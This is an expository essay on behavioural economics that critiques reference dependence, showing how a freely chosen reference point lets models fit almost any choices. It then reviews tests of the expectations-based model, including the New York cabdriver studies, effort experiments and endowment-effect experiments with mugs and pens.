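# Critiques of reference dependence: the free reference point and the limits of testing

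## The reference point as a free parameter

Reference dependence is the idea that people value an outcome partly or wholly by how it compares with a level they take as neutral, called the reference point. Outcomes above it count as gains and outcomes below it as losses, and losses usually weigh more than gains of the same size. The idea entered economics largely through prospect theory, an account of choice under risk published by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky in 1979. Economists have since applied it to working hours, house sales, investment and shopping. Its main competitor is expected utility theory, in which a person attaches a utility to each final level of wealth and picks the option with the highest average utility.

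Critics of reference dependence have long complained that prospect theory does not specify where the reference point lies. A modeller who can choose it after seeing what people did can fit a great deal of behaviour. For consumer purchases, we know fairly exactly how much behaviour can be fitted this way.

### Same outcomes, opposite choices

In Problem 11 of their paper, Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine that they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, and then to choose between an even chance of winning another 1,000 and a sure gain of 500. Of this group, 84% took the sure gain. In Problem 12, a different group of 68 people imagined having received 2,000 and chose between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. Of this second group, 69% took the gamble.

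In both problems, the safe option leaves people 1,500 above their initial wealth, and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 above it with equal chances. Under expected utility theory only final wealth matters, so a person should make the same choice in both. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that their subjects had ignored the bonus, which both options shared, and had looked only at the changes that followed. *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a survey by O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), restates this in terms of reference points, which are initial wealth plus 1,000 in Problem 11 and initial wealth plus 2,000 in Problem 12.

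The explanation also needs diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further unit of gain or loss matters less the farther it lies from the reference point. Suppose the value of a gain is its square root. The sure 500 is then worth about 22, and an even chance of 1,000 only about 16, so people take the sure gain. If the same amounts are losses, the sure loss hurts more than the gamble, so people take the risk. Loss aversion plays no part, because neither problem, seen this way, mixes gains with losses.

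The value function itself does not set the reference point at those two levels. If the reference point is initial wealth in both problems, every outcome is a gain and the theory predicts the safe choice in both. If it is initial wealth plus 2,000 in both, every outcome is a loss or a break-even and the theory predicts the gamble in both. If the two reference points in the published explanation are swapped, the theory predicts that people will gamble in Problem 11 and play safe in Problem 12. All four possible pairs of majority choices therefore fit some pair of reference points. Kahneman and Tversky's pair is by far the most natural, but only because the wording of each problem presents the bonus as already received.

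Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that the reference point is usually a person's current assets but can shift with the way a problem is presented and the person's expectations. One of their examples is a businessman who has already lost 2,000 and must choose between a sure 1,000 and an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. If he has come to terms with the loss, he sees both options as possible gains and should be more inclined to take the sure 1,000. If he has not, he sees a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing, and should be more willing to gamble. An observer who cannot tell whether he has adapted can account for either choice. Kahneman and Tversky also allowed for people who think in terms of total assets, as decision analysts advise. For these people, the reference point is zero wealth, every outcome is a gain, and the value function looks much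 like the one in the standard theory.

### The gain-loss model

Prospect theory began with gambles over money. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended it to ordinary goods, on the evidence that a change of reference point often reverses people's preferences. Most later work uses a formula that the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006:

v(x | r) = u(x) + μ(u(x) − u(r))

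Here x is the amount of a good a person ends up with and r is the reference point for that good. Ordinary utility, u(x), is the satisfaction a standard consumer would get. The term with μ is gain-loss utility, which is the gap between u(x) and u(r) multiplied by η if it is a gain and by ηλ if it is a loss. So η sets how much gains and losses matter, and λ, the coefficient of loss aversion, is the ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on gains. With several goods, each has its own reference point and the modeller adds up the results.

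O'Donoghue and Sprenger praise this formula for adding only two free parameters, η and λ, to a standard model's utility function. Tversky and Kahneman's earlier version let both the importance of gain-loss utility and the degree of loss aversion differ from good to good, so a modeller could assume loss aversion for mugs and none for money. Kőszegi and Rabin ruled that out. If η is 0 or λ is 1, the model makes the same predictions as the standard one. But the two parameters don't include the reference point, r, which can take a different value for every good and every decision. Kőszegi and Rabin meant to fix r by setting it equal to what the person expects to get. Without such a rule, a modeller has a free parameter for each observation.

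μ is linear on each side of the reference point, so the formula captures loss aversion but not diminishing sensitivity. Researchers can add curvature to μ, but most applications leave it out.

The formula also leaves open bracketing, meaning which choices a person evaluates together. The economist Paul Samuelson reported in 1963 that a colleague had refused a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, but had offered to take a hundred such tosses. Suppose that only gain-loss utility counts and that λ is 2.5. One toss then counts as 100 in gains (half of 200) and 125 in losses (half of 2.5 times 100), so the person declines. Two tosses taken as one bet have a one-in-four chance of losing 200, an even chance of winning 100 and a one-in-four chance of winning 400. This counts as 150 in gains and 125 in losses, so the person accepts. Someone who considers the two tosses one at a time refuses both. In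 experiments, subjects accept such bets more readily when the experimenter groups them explicitly.

A modeller must choose both a reference point and a bracket before the formula predicts anything, and the two choices interact. A daily earnings target, for example, makes sense only for a worker who evaluates each day separately. O'Donoghue and Sprenger therefore describe field tests of reference dependence as joint tests of loss aversion and the assumed bracket. If a prediction fails, the researcher cannot tell from the test which assumption to give up.

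Reference points vary widely across published applications. Researchers have used prior wealth for risky bets, the mug or pen that the subject already owns for exchange experiments, and a daily earnings target for cabdrivers. A study of American tax returns used a balance of zero due, and one of marathon runners used a round-number finishing time such as four hours. Studies of golf have used par, the suggested number of strokes for a hole, and studies of investors and home sellers have used the original purchase price. O'Donoghue and Sprenger are sympathetic to the theory and think many of these applications are successful, but they call the choice of reference point "a powerful degree of freedom" and add that applications often take advantage of it.

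Modellers have more freedom to choose the reference point in some of these cases than in others. Par is public before anyone putts. After allowing for distance, professional golfers' success rate is about two percentage points higher on putts for par than on putts for one under par. Prizes depend on total strokes, so it is hard to see why par should matter to a player unless it serves as a reference point. Even so, if the success rates had been the same, a defender could have kept the theory by moving the reference point to the tournament score. Modellers have far more freedom with an earnings target that exists only in a driver's head.

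### Why a free reference point fits any purchases

In *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (draft revised July 2026), Blow and Crawford ask whether, given a record of a consumer's purchases and the prices on several occasions, there are reference-dependent preferences under which every purchase was the best the consumer could afford. They assume no particular functional form, so a failure to fit cannot come from choosing the wrong one. Their Proposition 1 states that if the researcher may choose the reference points, such preferences exist for any purchases at any prices.

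An example with two goods and two days shows how this happens. On Monday the prices are 1 and 2, and a person buys one unit of the first good and two of the second, spending 5. On Tuesday the prices are 2 and 1, and the person buys two units of the first good and one of the second, again spending 5.

| | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of bundle bought | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
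| Monday | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

On each day the person could have bought the other day's bundle and had 1 left over. If more is better, Monday's purchase means that (1, 2) ranks above (2, 1), and Tuesday's means the reverse, so no fixed utility function fits both days. The two purchases violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which economists use to test for this kind of inconsistency, including longer cycles of choices. Purchases fit some ordinary utility function if and only if they satisfy GARP.

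Now suppose that the reference point on each day equals that day's purchase, every unit of either good has an ordinary utility of 0.5, η is 1 and λ is 4. One unit more than the reference point adds 0.5 of ordinary utility and 0.5 of gain, so total utility rises by 1. One unit less reduces ordinary utility by 0.5 and brings a loss of 4 times 0.5, so total utility falls by 2.5.

On Monday, giving up one unit of the second good frees enough money for two more units of the first. The swap brings a gain of 2 and a loss of 2.5, so the person doesn't make it. Giving up a unit of the first good pays for only half a unit of the second, which is even worse. The same holds on Tuesday with the goods exchanged. Loss aversion therefore makes both purchases the best available, even though together they contradict standard theory.

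The argument works for any number of goods and days. We can choose preferences under which an extra unit of each good is worth no more than its lowest recorded price and a lost unit is worth no less than its highest, and set each reference point equal to what the person bought. To depart from that purchase, the person must buy less of some goods to pay for more of others. The extra units are worth at most the money spent on them, and the lost units were worth at least the money saved. Since the person cannot spend more than was saved, no departure makes them better off. In the example, the lowest price of each good is 1 and the highest is 2, so values of 1 for an extra unit and 2.5 for a lost unit meet both conditions.

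Whether the model fits depends on the size of the loss aversion as well as the placement of the reference point. At a λ of 2, with everything else in the example unchanged, losing a unit lowers utility by at most 1.5 wherever the reference point lies, while two extra units add at least 2. The person should therefore swap on Monday, so the model fails to fit the example. A separate measurement of λ could thus give this version of the model some testable content, even if nobody knew the reference points. But if no good's highest price is more than one and a half times its lowest, a λ of 2 is enough to fit every possible set of purchases.

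Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, had made a similar criticism of Kőszegi and Rabin's model. Freeman (2013), in *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence*, restates their result. For choices among sure options, the model requires only that the choices follow from some complete ranking of pairs, which may contain cycles. Blow and Crawford point out that the preferences in Gul and Pesendorfer's proof are peculiar, because the strength of loss aversion varies wildly with the number of options. Proposition 1 avoids the objection, which a defender could have raised against the earlier proof, that nobody believes people have such preferences. Its preferences are continuous, favour more of every good, and resemble those that applied economists routinely assume.

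A good fit is therefore no evidence for reference dependence if the researcher chose the reference points to produce it. It also doesn't help predict the next purchase. To predict Wednesday's purchase, the modeller in the example would need Wednesday's reference point, which is whatever the person buys that day. Blow and Crawford suspect that statistical studies which estimate reference points as hidden quantities may reflect their other assumptions as much as reference dependence. *Reference Dependence and Random Attention* (2021) reaches a similar view using a model in which people do not always notice every option. If the reference point is unobserved and also varies, an analyst can infer little about preferences without restricting how the reference point is determined.

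### Known reference points are not enough

Blow and Crawford's Proposition 2 shows that the difficulty mostly remains even when the reference points are measured, unless the model also has constant sensitivity. Under constant sensitivity, a person's ranking of bundles may depend on which goods are in gain and which are in loss, but not on how far away the reference point is. The straight-line formula above has this property, but a model with diminishing sensitivity does not.

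In the two-day example, suppose that a reliable measurement puts the reference point at 0.5 units of each good on Monday and 0.6 units of each on Tuesday. Both bundles are then gains in both goods on both days. Under constant sensitivity, one ranking must cover both days, so the purchases refute the model. Without constant sensitivity, the ranking may change when the reference point moves from 0.5 to 0.6, so the purchases would refute the model only if the reference point had been exactly the same on both days.

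Proposition 2 generalizes this. If the purchases made at each reference point satisfy GARP, some reference-dependent preferences fit all the data, even if purchases made at different reference points conflict. The proof gives each reference point its own utility function. If the reference point is, say, a running average of past earnings, it will change slightly almost every day, so few observations will share one, and a single observation cannot violate GARP. The data can reject reference-dependent preferences only if purchases made at the same reference point would also reject the standard model, so reference dependence adds no testable predictions of its own.

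Economists had generally treated constant sensitivity as a simplification. If Blow and Crawford are right, the testability of the model for consumer demand depends on it. This is awkward for the theory as a whole, because diminishing sensitivity produced the opposite majorities in Problems 11 and 12. If the value function were a straight line on each side of the reference point and every unit of money had equal utility, people would be indifferent between the options in both problems.

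A reasonable objection to Proposition 2 is that it permits preferences that change abruptly when the reference point moves slightly, which few people would accept as psychology. Blow and Crawford acknowledge that their construction may need such jumps when nearby reference points are paired with very different budgets, and they have not worked out what requiring smooth change would rule out. They note that limiting how sensitivity varies, short of making it constant, yields no refutable implications in their setting. The objection has some force for data with many close reference points, but little for data with a few that are far apart.

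Both propositions concern purchases from ordinary budgets, where a person faces fixed prices and can buy any combination they can afford. Experiments can offer other kinds of choice, and Blow and Crawford say that these can reveal more about preferences and get around even a result like Proposition 1. Problems 11 and 12, for example, vary the description while holding the final outcomes fixed, which doesn't happen in ordinary purchases. An experimenter may also be able to keep the reference point constant while changing the prices, and so create the groups that Proposition 2 requires. Freeman showed that choices among lotteries can refute a version of the expectations-based model even when nobody observes the expectations.

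In applied work, researchers usually have a fair idea of the reference point but cannot predict it precisely. Blow and Crawford looked for results that would cover this case and found none that were informative.

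## Rules and tests for identifying the reference point

To test reference dependence, researchers need a rule that fixes the reference point before they look at the choices. The most influential rule sets the reference point equal to what the person expects to get. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) uses recent expectations and assumes that they are rational, meaning that people correctly predict the prices or wages they may face and how they will respond to each.

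### Expectations as the reference point

Earlier work had mostly used the status quo, what a person already has, as the reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin pointed out that in nearly all the experiments behind that choice, subjects probably expected to keep what they had, so the results fit either the status quo or expectations as the reference point. The two rules differ in other settings. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will probably feel a loss, even if the salary makes them richer than before. The reference point is what the person expected slightly earlier, so someone who learns five minutes ahead that a long-expected $100 is not coming still feels the loss, even though they correct their beliefs at once. Expectations can also be uncertain. To someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100, getting $50 is partly a gain and partly a loss.

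Using expectations as the reference point is circular, because what people expect depends on what they plan to do, and what they want to do depends on what they expect. Kőszegi and Rabin dealt with this by defining a personal equilibrium as a plan that a person would still want to carry out after coming to expect it. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper in ordinary utility, η is 1, λ is 3, and the shopper knows the price will be $150. A shopper who expected to buy will do so, even though the shoes cost $50 more than they are worth, because backing out would mean a loss of shoes that counts as 300 and a gain of only 150 for the money saved. A shopper who expected not to buy would feel the $150 as a loss, and so does not buy. Both plans are personal equilibria at any price between $50 and $200.

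Kőszegi and Rabin assumed that people pick whichever of these plans leaves them best off, and they called that plan the preferred personal equilibrium. Here that plan is not to buy. The shopper buys only if the price is $100 or less, just as a standard consumer would.

More generally, if people face no uncertainty and μ is a straight line on each side of the reference point, the preferred personal equilibrium is always the standard choice. A freely chosen reference point could explain the contradictory purchases on Monday and Tuesday, but if the person had known the prices in advance, those purchases would refute this version of the model.

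The model makes distinctive predictions under uncertainty. Suppose the shopper expects a 10% chance of getting the shoes free and a 90% chance that they will be far too expensive, but then finds an unforeseen price in between. With the same η and λ, the shopper will pay up to $55. If the chance of free shoes had been 90%, the shopper would pay up to $95, because going without them would feel much more like a loss.

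Kőszegi and Rabin wrote that their approach moves economics closer to a "zero-degrees-of-freedom" way of adding reference dependence to any standard model, but they acknowledged that it still requires judgement. The modeller must decide when the person began to think about the decision. A shopper who has considered buying shoes for weeks has expectations formed before seeing the price, while one who first thinks of buying them on seeing the price tag does not. The modeller must also decide what counts as a separate good. If two nearly identical brands of orange juice are treated as separate goods, the model predicts that a loss-averse person would refuse to swap six ounces of one for eight ounces of the other, which is hard to believe.

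### Surprise, planning and commitment

The timing of a decision gives the modeller some further freedom. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person who has an equal chance of ending up with $999,900 or $1,000,100 and can pay to receive the average, $1,000,000, for certain instead. They calculate the most this person would pay in three situations, keeping the person's preferences the same.

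| Situation | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|
| The choice is a surprise, and the person had expected $1,000,000 | $9.17 |
| The person foresees the choice but makes it at the last minute (preferred personal equilibrium) | $48 |
| The person commits long before the outcome (choice-acclimating personal equilibrium) | $71 |

In the surprise case the premium is an unexpected loss, so the person will pay little for insurance. Someone who has planned to insure expects to pay the premium and doesn't feel it as a loss. But a planner cannot stick to every plan. At a premium of $60, a person who expected to insure would be tempted at the last minute to take the gamble, which would leave them either $160 better off than expected or $40 worse off. A person who commits early doesn't face this temptation and so will pay more.

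Kőszegi and Rabin admit that their theory does not specify how long new beliefs take to become part of the reference point, so it may be unclear whether a decision counts as planned or committed. They think the answer will usually be obvious. For example, insurance on a rented car or a pair of skis is closer to a last-minute choice, and most other insurance is closer to an early commitment. They add that observed choices can show which concept applies, but a modeller who uses choices this way cannot also count them as a test of the theory. The surprise case gives the modeller even more freedom, because the modeller must also say what the person had expected. If the person had expected $1,000,100, someone would have to pay them $33 to give up the gamble. Still, picking one of three concepts for a whole study gives a modeller much less freedom than picking a reference point for every observation.

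### Testing the rule without observing expectations

Gul and Pesendorfer objected to the new rule. In Freeman's summary, their objection is that models of this kind may succeed only because they add an unobservable variable, the reference point, which the modeller uses at their discretion. Gul and Pesendorfer's formal result used personal equilibrium without requiring people to pick the best of their self-fulfilling plans. Freeman's reply relies on adding that requirement.

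*Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices* (Freeman, 2016) gives an example with η = 1 and λ = 3. A person offered a sure $1,000 or a 50% chance of $2,900 takes the sure $1,000. Suppose a third option is added, a gamble that pays nothing half the time, $2,000 a quarter of the time and $4,100 a quarter of the time. The person can no longer plan on the $1,000, because anyone who expected it would prefer the new gamble when choosing. They choose the 50% chance of $2,900. Under standard theory, adding an option that the person doesn't choose cannot reverse their preference between the other two.

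The model still rules out some reversals. Someone who would pick A over B, and A over C, must also be willing to pick A when all three are available. The example satisfies this condition because the person would take the new gamble over the sure $1,000 if those were the only options. Freeman proves that this condition and two others capture everything the model implies when nobody observes expectations and the modeller assumes no functional form.

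People in experiments have made choices that break the condition. In the attraction effect, for example, people who prefer A to B switch to B after the experimenter adds C, which is similar to B but clearly worse. Kőszegi and Rabin's model is therefore falsifiable, and it fails as a general account of choice, although Freeman notes that they did not design it to explain such choices. Researchers can seldom check Freeman's conditions with field data, however, because they must observe the same person choosing from several overlapping sets of options.

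### The cabdriver dispute

Many cabdrivers choose their own hours, which makes them useful for testing theories of labour supply. In standard theory, drivers should work longer on days when driving pays more per hour, unless the extra income makes them want much more leisure. But Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found that drivers worked fewer hours on those days. They suggested that drivers decide their hours one day at a time and aim for a daily earnings target, which they reach sooner when hourly earnings are high.

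Kőszegi and Rabin suggested that the target is what the driver expects to earn. A driver who usually makes $200 but expects $300 on a holiday has a target of $300 that day. The driver therefore has a reason to go home early after an unexpectedly good morning, but not on a day that is predictably good. This could reconcile the cabdriver results with studies in which stadium vendors and bicycle messengers took on more work when they knew it would pay better.

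The economist Henry Farber disagreed with the target explanation. Using new records from 21 New York drivers, he found in 2005 that the decision to stop depended mainly on hours worked and little on the money earned so far. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), he tested the idea on more favorable terms by estimating each driver's target as an unobserved quantity. The model with targets fitted the data better than the standard model. But the estimated target varied greatly from day to day for the same driver, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. Farber concluded that such targets were of little use for predicting when drivers would stop.

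Kőszegi and Rabin had already replied to an early version of this argument, saying that targets should vary because expectations do. In *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, Crawford and Meng (2011) followed this up using Farber's data. They replaced the hidden targets with averages of each driver's past earnings and hours, and obtained stable estimates. The hours target also helped to explain Farber's earlier result. On a day that starts well, a driver reaches the earnings target first and keeps working towards the hours target, so hours seem to determine when the driver stops, whereas earnings matter more on a slow day.

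Later studies did not settle the matter. In 2015, Farber analysed several years of trips by all New York cabs and found that most drivers worked longer when they could earn more. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), Thakral and Tô found that money earned late in a shift makes a driver more likely to stop, while money earned early has much less effect. They explain this with a target that adjusts during the shift, after a lag, when earnings differ from what the driver expected. Their model could reconcile some of the conflicting findings, but it adds another quantity to estimate, the speed of adjustment.

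In *Expectations-based Reference-Dependence and Labor Supply*, Crawford, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked cabdrivers directly what they expected, so they did not have to infer expectations from past averages. But the answers don't show that drivers measure gains and losses from the level they report.

In 2026, Blow and Crawford reanalyzed the data on Farber's 21 drivers without most of the earlier assumptions about the form of preferences. They kept the assumption of constant sensitivity and, in their main comparison, used each driver's average on other shifts as the reference point. Seven drivers satisfy the standard model exactly, but most of these have few recorded shifts, and a short record can satisfy a model by chance.

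A reference-dependent model can fit anything the standard model fits, so comparing fit alone would favor it. Blow and Crawford therefore score a model for each driver by taking its fit and subtracting the chance that random choices would satisfy the model exactly. Fit runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the driver's choices come to a set that the model allows. A perfect fit scores only 0.05 if 95% of random data would also satisfy the model, while a fit of 0.8 scores 0.7 if only 10% would.

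For the seven drivers with the most shifts, the computer found no random data that satisfied either model, so it could not measure fit. Six others have ten shifts or fewer. Among the remaining eight, the model with targets for both hours and earnings scores higher for five and the standard model for three. Two of those three satisfy the standard model exactly, so a more flexible model could not have scored higher. Across all 21 drivers, the average difference is 0.029 in favour of reference dependence, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

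The result also depends on the reference point. When Blow and Crawford use the driver's previous shift instead of an average, the eight drivers split four to four. With that reference point and a target for hours alone, the standard model does significantly better. They reasonably conclude that nobody should rule out reference dependence in advance, but these data give little reason to assume it.

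### Experiments on effort

In a laboratory, researchers can set expectations instead of inferring them. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, paid people for a dull counting task that they could stop at any time. Each person had an even chance of receiving either their earnings or a fixed payment, which was 3 euros for one group and 7 euros for the other. The fixed payment did not depend on effort, so in standard theory it should not affect when people stop. But if people compare their pay with what they expected, earning less than the fixed payment feels like a loss, and they have a reason to keep working until their earnings match it.

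People in the 7-euro group worked longer, earning about 9.20 euros on average before they stopped, compared with about 7.40 in the other group. In each group, people most often stopped when their earnings equaled the fixed payment. A 2016 replication project, also led by Colin Camerer, repeated the experiment with more people and found a smaller difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant.

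Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, used a similar task but varied the chances of different fixed payments. The expectations model predicts that effort should rise steadily as higher payments become more likely, but effort did not follow this pattern. This result is more damaging to the model than the weak replication, because the model clearly predicted the direction of the change. Other experiments have tested the expectations rule by giving people mugs and pens.

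### Gain-loss feelings or distorted probabilities

Even if the reference point is known, researchers may be unable to measure how much it matters. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, although they acknowledge clear evidence that people don't. Prospect theory includes both distorted probabilities and a reference point, and O'Donoghue and Sprenger note that the two can lead to similar or identical predictions.

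Consider a gamble that gives the worse of two outcomes with probability p, and a person who has committed to it early, so that the gamble itself is the reference point. The person may get the worse outcome and compare it with the better one, or the reverse. Each comparison has a weight of p(1 − p), but the loss counts λ times as much as the gain. If ordinary utility is linear, the effect is the same as moving a weight of p(1 − p)Λ from the better outcome to the worse, where Λ = η(λ − 1). If the person also treats the probability p as if it were π(p), the total weight on the worse outcome is

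Ω(p) = π(p) + π(p)(1 − π(p))Λ

Choices between two-outcome gambles reveal only the weight Ω(p). Suppose that people facing a 10% chance of a loss buy insurance as if the chance were 19%. They may judge the probability correctly and have a Λ of 1, or they may have no gain-loss feelings and treat 10% as 19%. A Λ of 0.5 with a distorted probability of about 13% fits as well. For any Λ between 0 and 1, some π(p) reproduces the observed weight at every probability, so no number of such choices can identify Λ. Even if we knew that people used the true probabilities, we could not separate η from λ, because an η of 1 with a λ of 2 gives the same Λ as an η of 0.5 with a λ of 3.

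An experimenter could help separate the effects of gain-loss feelings from those of distorted probabilities by changing what people expect while keeping the gamble the same. Gain-loss feelings give people a reason to pay more for insurance after an early commitment than after a surprise, but distorted probabilities alone do not.

### Direct tests of the reference point

Some researchers have tried to infer the reference point from choices without assuming a rule for it. Werner and Zank (2019), in *A Revealed Reference Point for Prospect Theory*, set out conditions under which it can be inferred from choices between gambles. This is possible in principle because, under prospect theory, people can treat the probabilities of gains and losses differently, so their behaviour can change at the reference point.

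Rees-Jones and Wang (2022), in *An Approach to Testing Reference Points*, test candidate reference points one at a time by checking whether a change in payments and an equal change in the candidate offset each other. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 30 and the candidate is 20, so the person faces a loss of 10 or a gain of 10. If the experimenter adds 5 to both payments and raises the candidate to 25, the gains and losses stay the same. Someone who uses that reference point should choose as before, while someone who uses a different one may not. The test works best for small sums, where the extra money hardly changes ordinary utility.

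Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, compared several candidate rules using choices between gambles worth up to a week's salary. The two most common reference points were the status quo and the largest amount a person could be sure of getting. For example, if one gamble pays at least 10 and the other at least 20, that amount is 20. They found little support for reference points based on expectations.

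The expectations rule could explain why some people used the status quo as their reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that people in most experiments don't know what choices they will face, so the choices surprise them. If people arrived expecting to leave with what they brought, the status quo would be their reference point. But this argument doesn't explain why others used the largest sure amount, which depends on gambles they had not yet seen when they arrived.

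## Which effects need reference dependence

Prospect theory combines three claims about how people value outcomes: reference dependence, loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. Someone could compare every outcome with a reference point and still weigh gains and losses equally, yet people often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for all three. Rees-Jones and Wang note that many researchers regard reference dependence as the best supported part of prospect theory, while the importance of loss aversion is openly disputed.

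Each effect in the table needs a reference point, at least on its usual explanation. The other columns show what else that explanation needs.

| Effect | Loss aversion | Diminishing sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| People choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses | No | Yes |
| Owners ask more for an object than buyers offer | Yes | No |
| People refuse small favourable bets | Yes | No |
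| Investors sell winning shares before losing ones | No | Not if they discount the future |
| Marathon times cluster just under round numbers | Yes, unless beating the number brings its own reward | No |

### The endowment effect

People often ask much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. The economist Richard Thaler named this the endowment effect in 1980. His example was a Mr. R, who bought wine for about $5 a bottle and a few years later refused an offer of $100 a bottle, although he had never paid more than $35 for one.

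Thaler explained the effect by loss aversion, and the gain-loss formula shows how. Suppose a mug is worth 4 in ordinary utility, each unit of money is worth 1, η is 1 and λ is 3. An owner who keeps the mug has a utility of 4. Selling it at a price p brings p in ordinary utility and another p as a gain, minus 3 times 4 for the loss of the mug. The owner therefore sells only if 2p − 12 is at least 4, which requires a price of at least 8. A buyer gets 4 from the mug and another 4 from gaining it, but the price counts once as money spent and three times as a loss, so the buyer offers at most 2. Someone who owns no mug and chooses between a mug and a sum of money sees both as gains, and values the mug at 4.

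Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found in 1990 that sellers of mugs and pens typically asked two or three times what buyers offered. The median ratio was 2.6 in a later survey of 50 studies, which O'Donoghue and Sprenger cite. With η at 1, a λ of about 2.2 would produce that ratio.

The rest of the pattern fits less well. The formula implies that the ratio of sellers' prices to choosers' equals the ratio of choosers' to buyers', as with 8, 4 and 2 in the example. In the experiments, choosers valued the mug only a little more than buyers did, and far less than sellers. A modeller can match this by assuming loss aversion for mugs but not for money, so that buyers and choosers in the example would both value the mug at 4 and sellers at 8. But Kőszegi and Rabin's version of the formula rules out that assumption.

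Other experiments don't use money. In 1989, Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. A third group started with nothing and chose one of the two. People who started with a mug were the most likely to end up with one, those who started with chocolate were the least likely, and the third group fell in between.

### Experience, procedures and inertia

In studies published in 2003 and 2004, the economist John List observed dealers and ordinary visitors at a sports-card show. Visitors who seldom traded showed a clear endowment effect for sports memorabilia and for mugs and candy bars. More experienced visitors showed a weaker effect, and professional dealers seemed to show none. The effect may therefore matter little in markets where most traders are experienced.

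Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that the experiments may create the endowment effect. Subjects may infer what the experimenter hopes to see from the words used when handing over a mug, or from the sight and feel of it. They may also misunderstand how to state a price, for example by asking for more than they would accept, as people do when they haggle. With a full set of controls for such problems, the effect disappeared. Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied to critics in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, writing that procedures could turn the gap in prices "on and off". They said their only aim had been to learn whether the earlier experiments with goods such as mugs supported the usual theory.

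The consumer researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker proposed in 2018 that people keep what they have because they need a reason to act. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins (2019) describes their experiments, in which many subjects preferred not to swap one $20 bill for another, although they had nothing to lose by it. The question was hypothetical, and even a trivial swap takes some effort. In other research, a nickel was enough to get people to trade identical goods.

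Gal and Rucker's experiment with pens and chocolate bars is more convincing. When they asked people whether they wanted to exchange what they had received, the usual endowment effect appeared. When they asked people which of the two they wanted, so that keeping the object also required a decision, about the same share chose the pen whatever they had started with. Loss aversion alone would predict the effect in both versions, because giving up the object is a loss in both.

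### Can a change of reference point explain the exceptions?

Defenders of the loss-aversion account replied that trading experience and experimental procedures change the reference point. A dealer who expects to sell a card doesn't think of it as something to keep, so parting with it is not a loss. Plott and Zeiler's controls may have stopped subjects from feeling that they owned the mug. Collins points out that a defender could also say that Gal and Rucker's forced choice changed the reference point, though he finds such ad hoc explanations unsatisfying.

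No result can refute the reply in this form, because whenever the effect is absent, its defenders can say that the reference point was something other than the object. The reply becomes testable only if they say beforehand what moves the reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin suggested that expectations move it. On their account, inexperienced subjects soon expect to leave with the object, while dealers expect to trade it. In 2009, Knetsch and Wong designed procedures to change what subjects expected, and their results fit this suggestion.

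The full expectations model, however, has trouble producing an endowment effect. Everyone in a standard exchange experiment can leave with either a mug or a pen, regardless of which they were given, so a person who follows the best plan they can stick to will plan to leave with the one they like more. To get an endowment effect, a modeller must assume either that the chance to trade comes as a surprise or that ownership somehow leads people to settle on a worse plan.

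Researchers can test whether plans matter by adding a chance that a trade will not go through. Suppose someone has received a pen and may ask to swap it for a mug worth 4, again with an η of 1 and a λ of 3. If the reference point is the pen, this person keeps it whenever it is worth at least 2, and the chance of a failed trade makes no difference. If the reference point follows the person's plan, they keep the pen only if it is worth at least 4 when trades always succeed, about 2.7 when they fail 10% of the time, and 2 when they fail 90% of the time. In that case, a higher chance of failure should make people less willing to trade.

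In a 2011 experiment by Ericson and Fuster, 45 subjects were more willing to trade when the trade had a 10% chance of failing than when it had a 90% chance. Their second experiment, which asked subjects to state prices, also supported an effect of expectations, but a replication of it found only a marginally significant effect in the same direction. Heffetz and List ran three experiments with 560 subjects in all, published in 2014. They found no significant difference in willingness to trade between chances of 10% and 90%, or between 1% and 99%, but found an ordinary endowment effect whatever the chance.

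*Randomizing Endowments* (Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger, 2019) reversed the design: subjects might have to trade even if they chose not to. People who expect to end up with the other item should become attached to it, so the endowment effect should shrink as the chance of a forced trade rises, and could reverse, with buyers offering more than sellers ask. The effect never reversed in three experiments with 930 subjects. O'Donoghue and Sprenger report that sellers asked about 50% more than buyers offered when there was no chance of a forced trade, and that the gap was about as large in two of the experiments when a forced trade was possible. In the other, prices moved in the predicted direction.

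In the working paper, Götte, Cerulli-Harms and Sprenger (2014) wrote that their results "uniformly reject" the predictions. In the published version, they found "some tentative support" for an effect of forced trades, but warned that small changes in the design altered the results.

Tying the defenders' reply to expectations made it testable, and it mostly failed in the larger experiments. O'Donoghue and Sprenger suggest that subjects quickly come to expect to keep what they receive and pay little attention to the chances they are told about. That would fit most of the results. But if people still expect to keep a mug after learning that they may have to give it up, the expectations rule is hard to tell apart from the older rule that the reference point is whatever a person owns.

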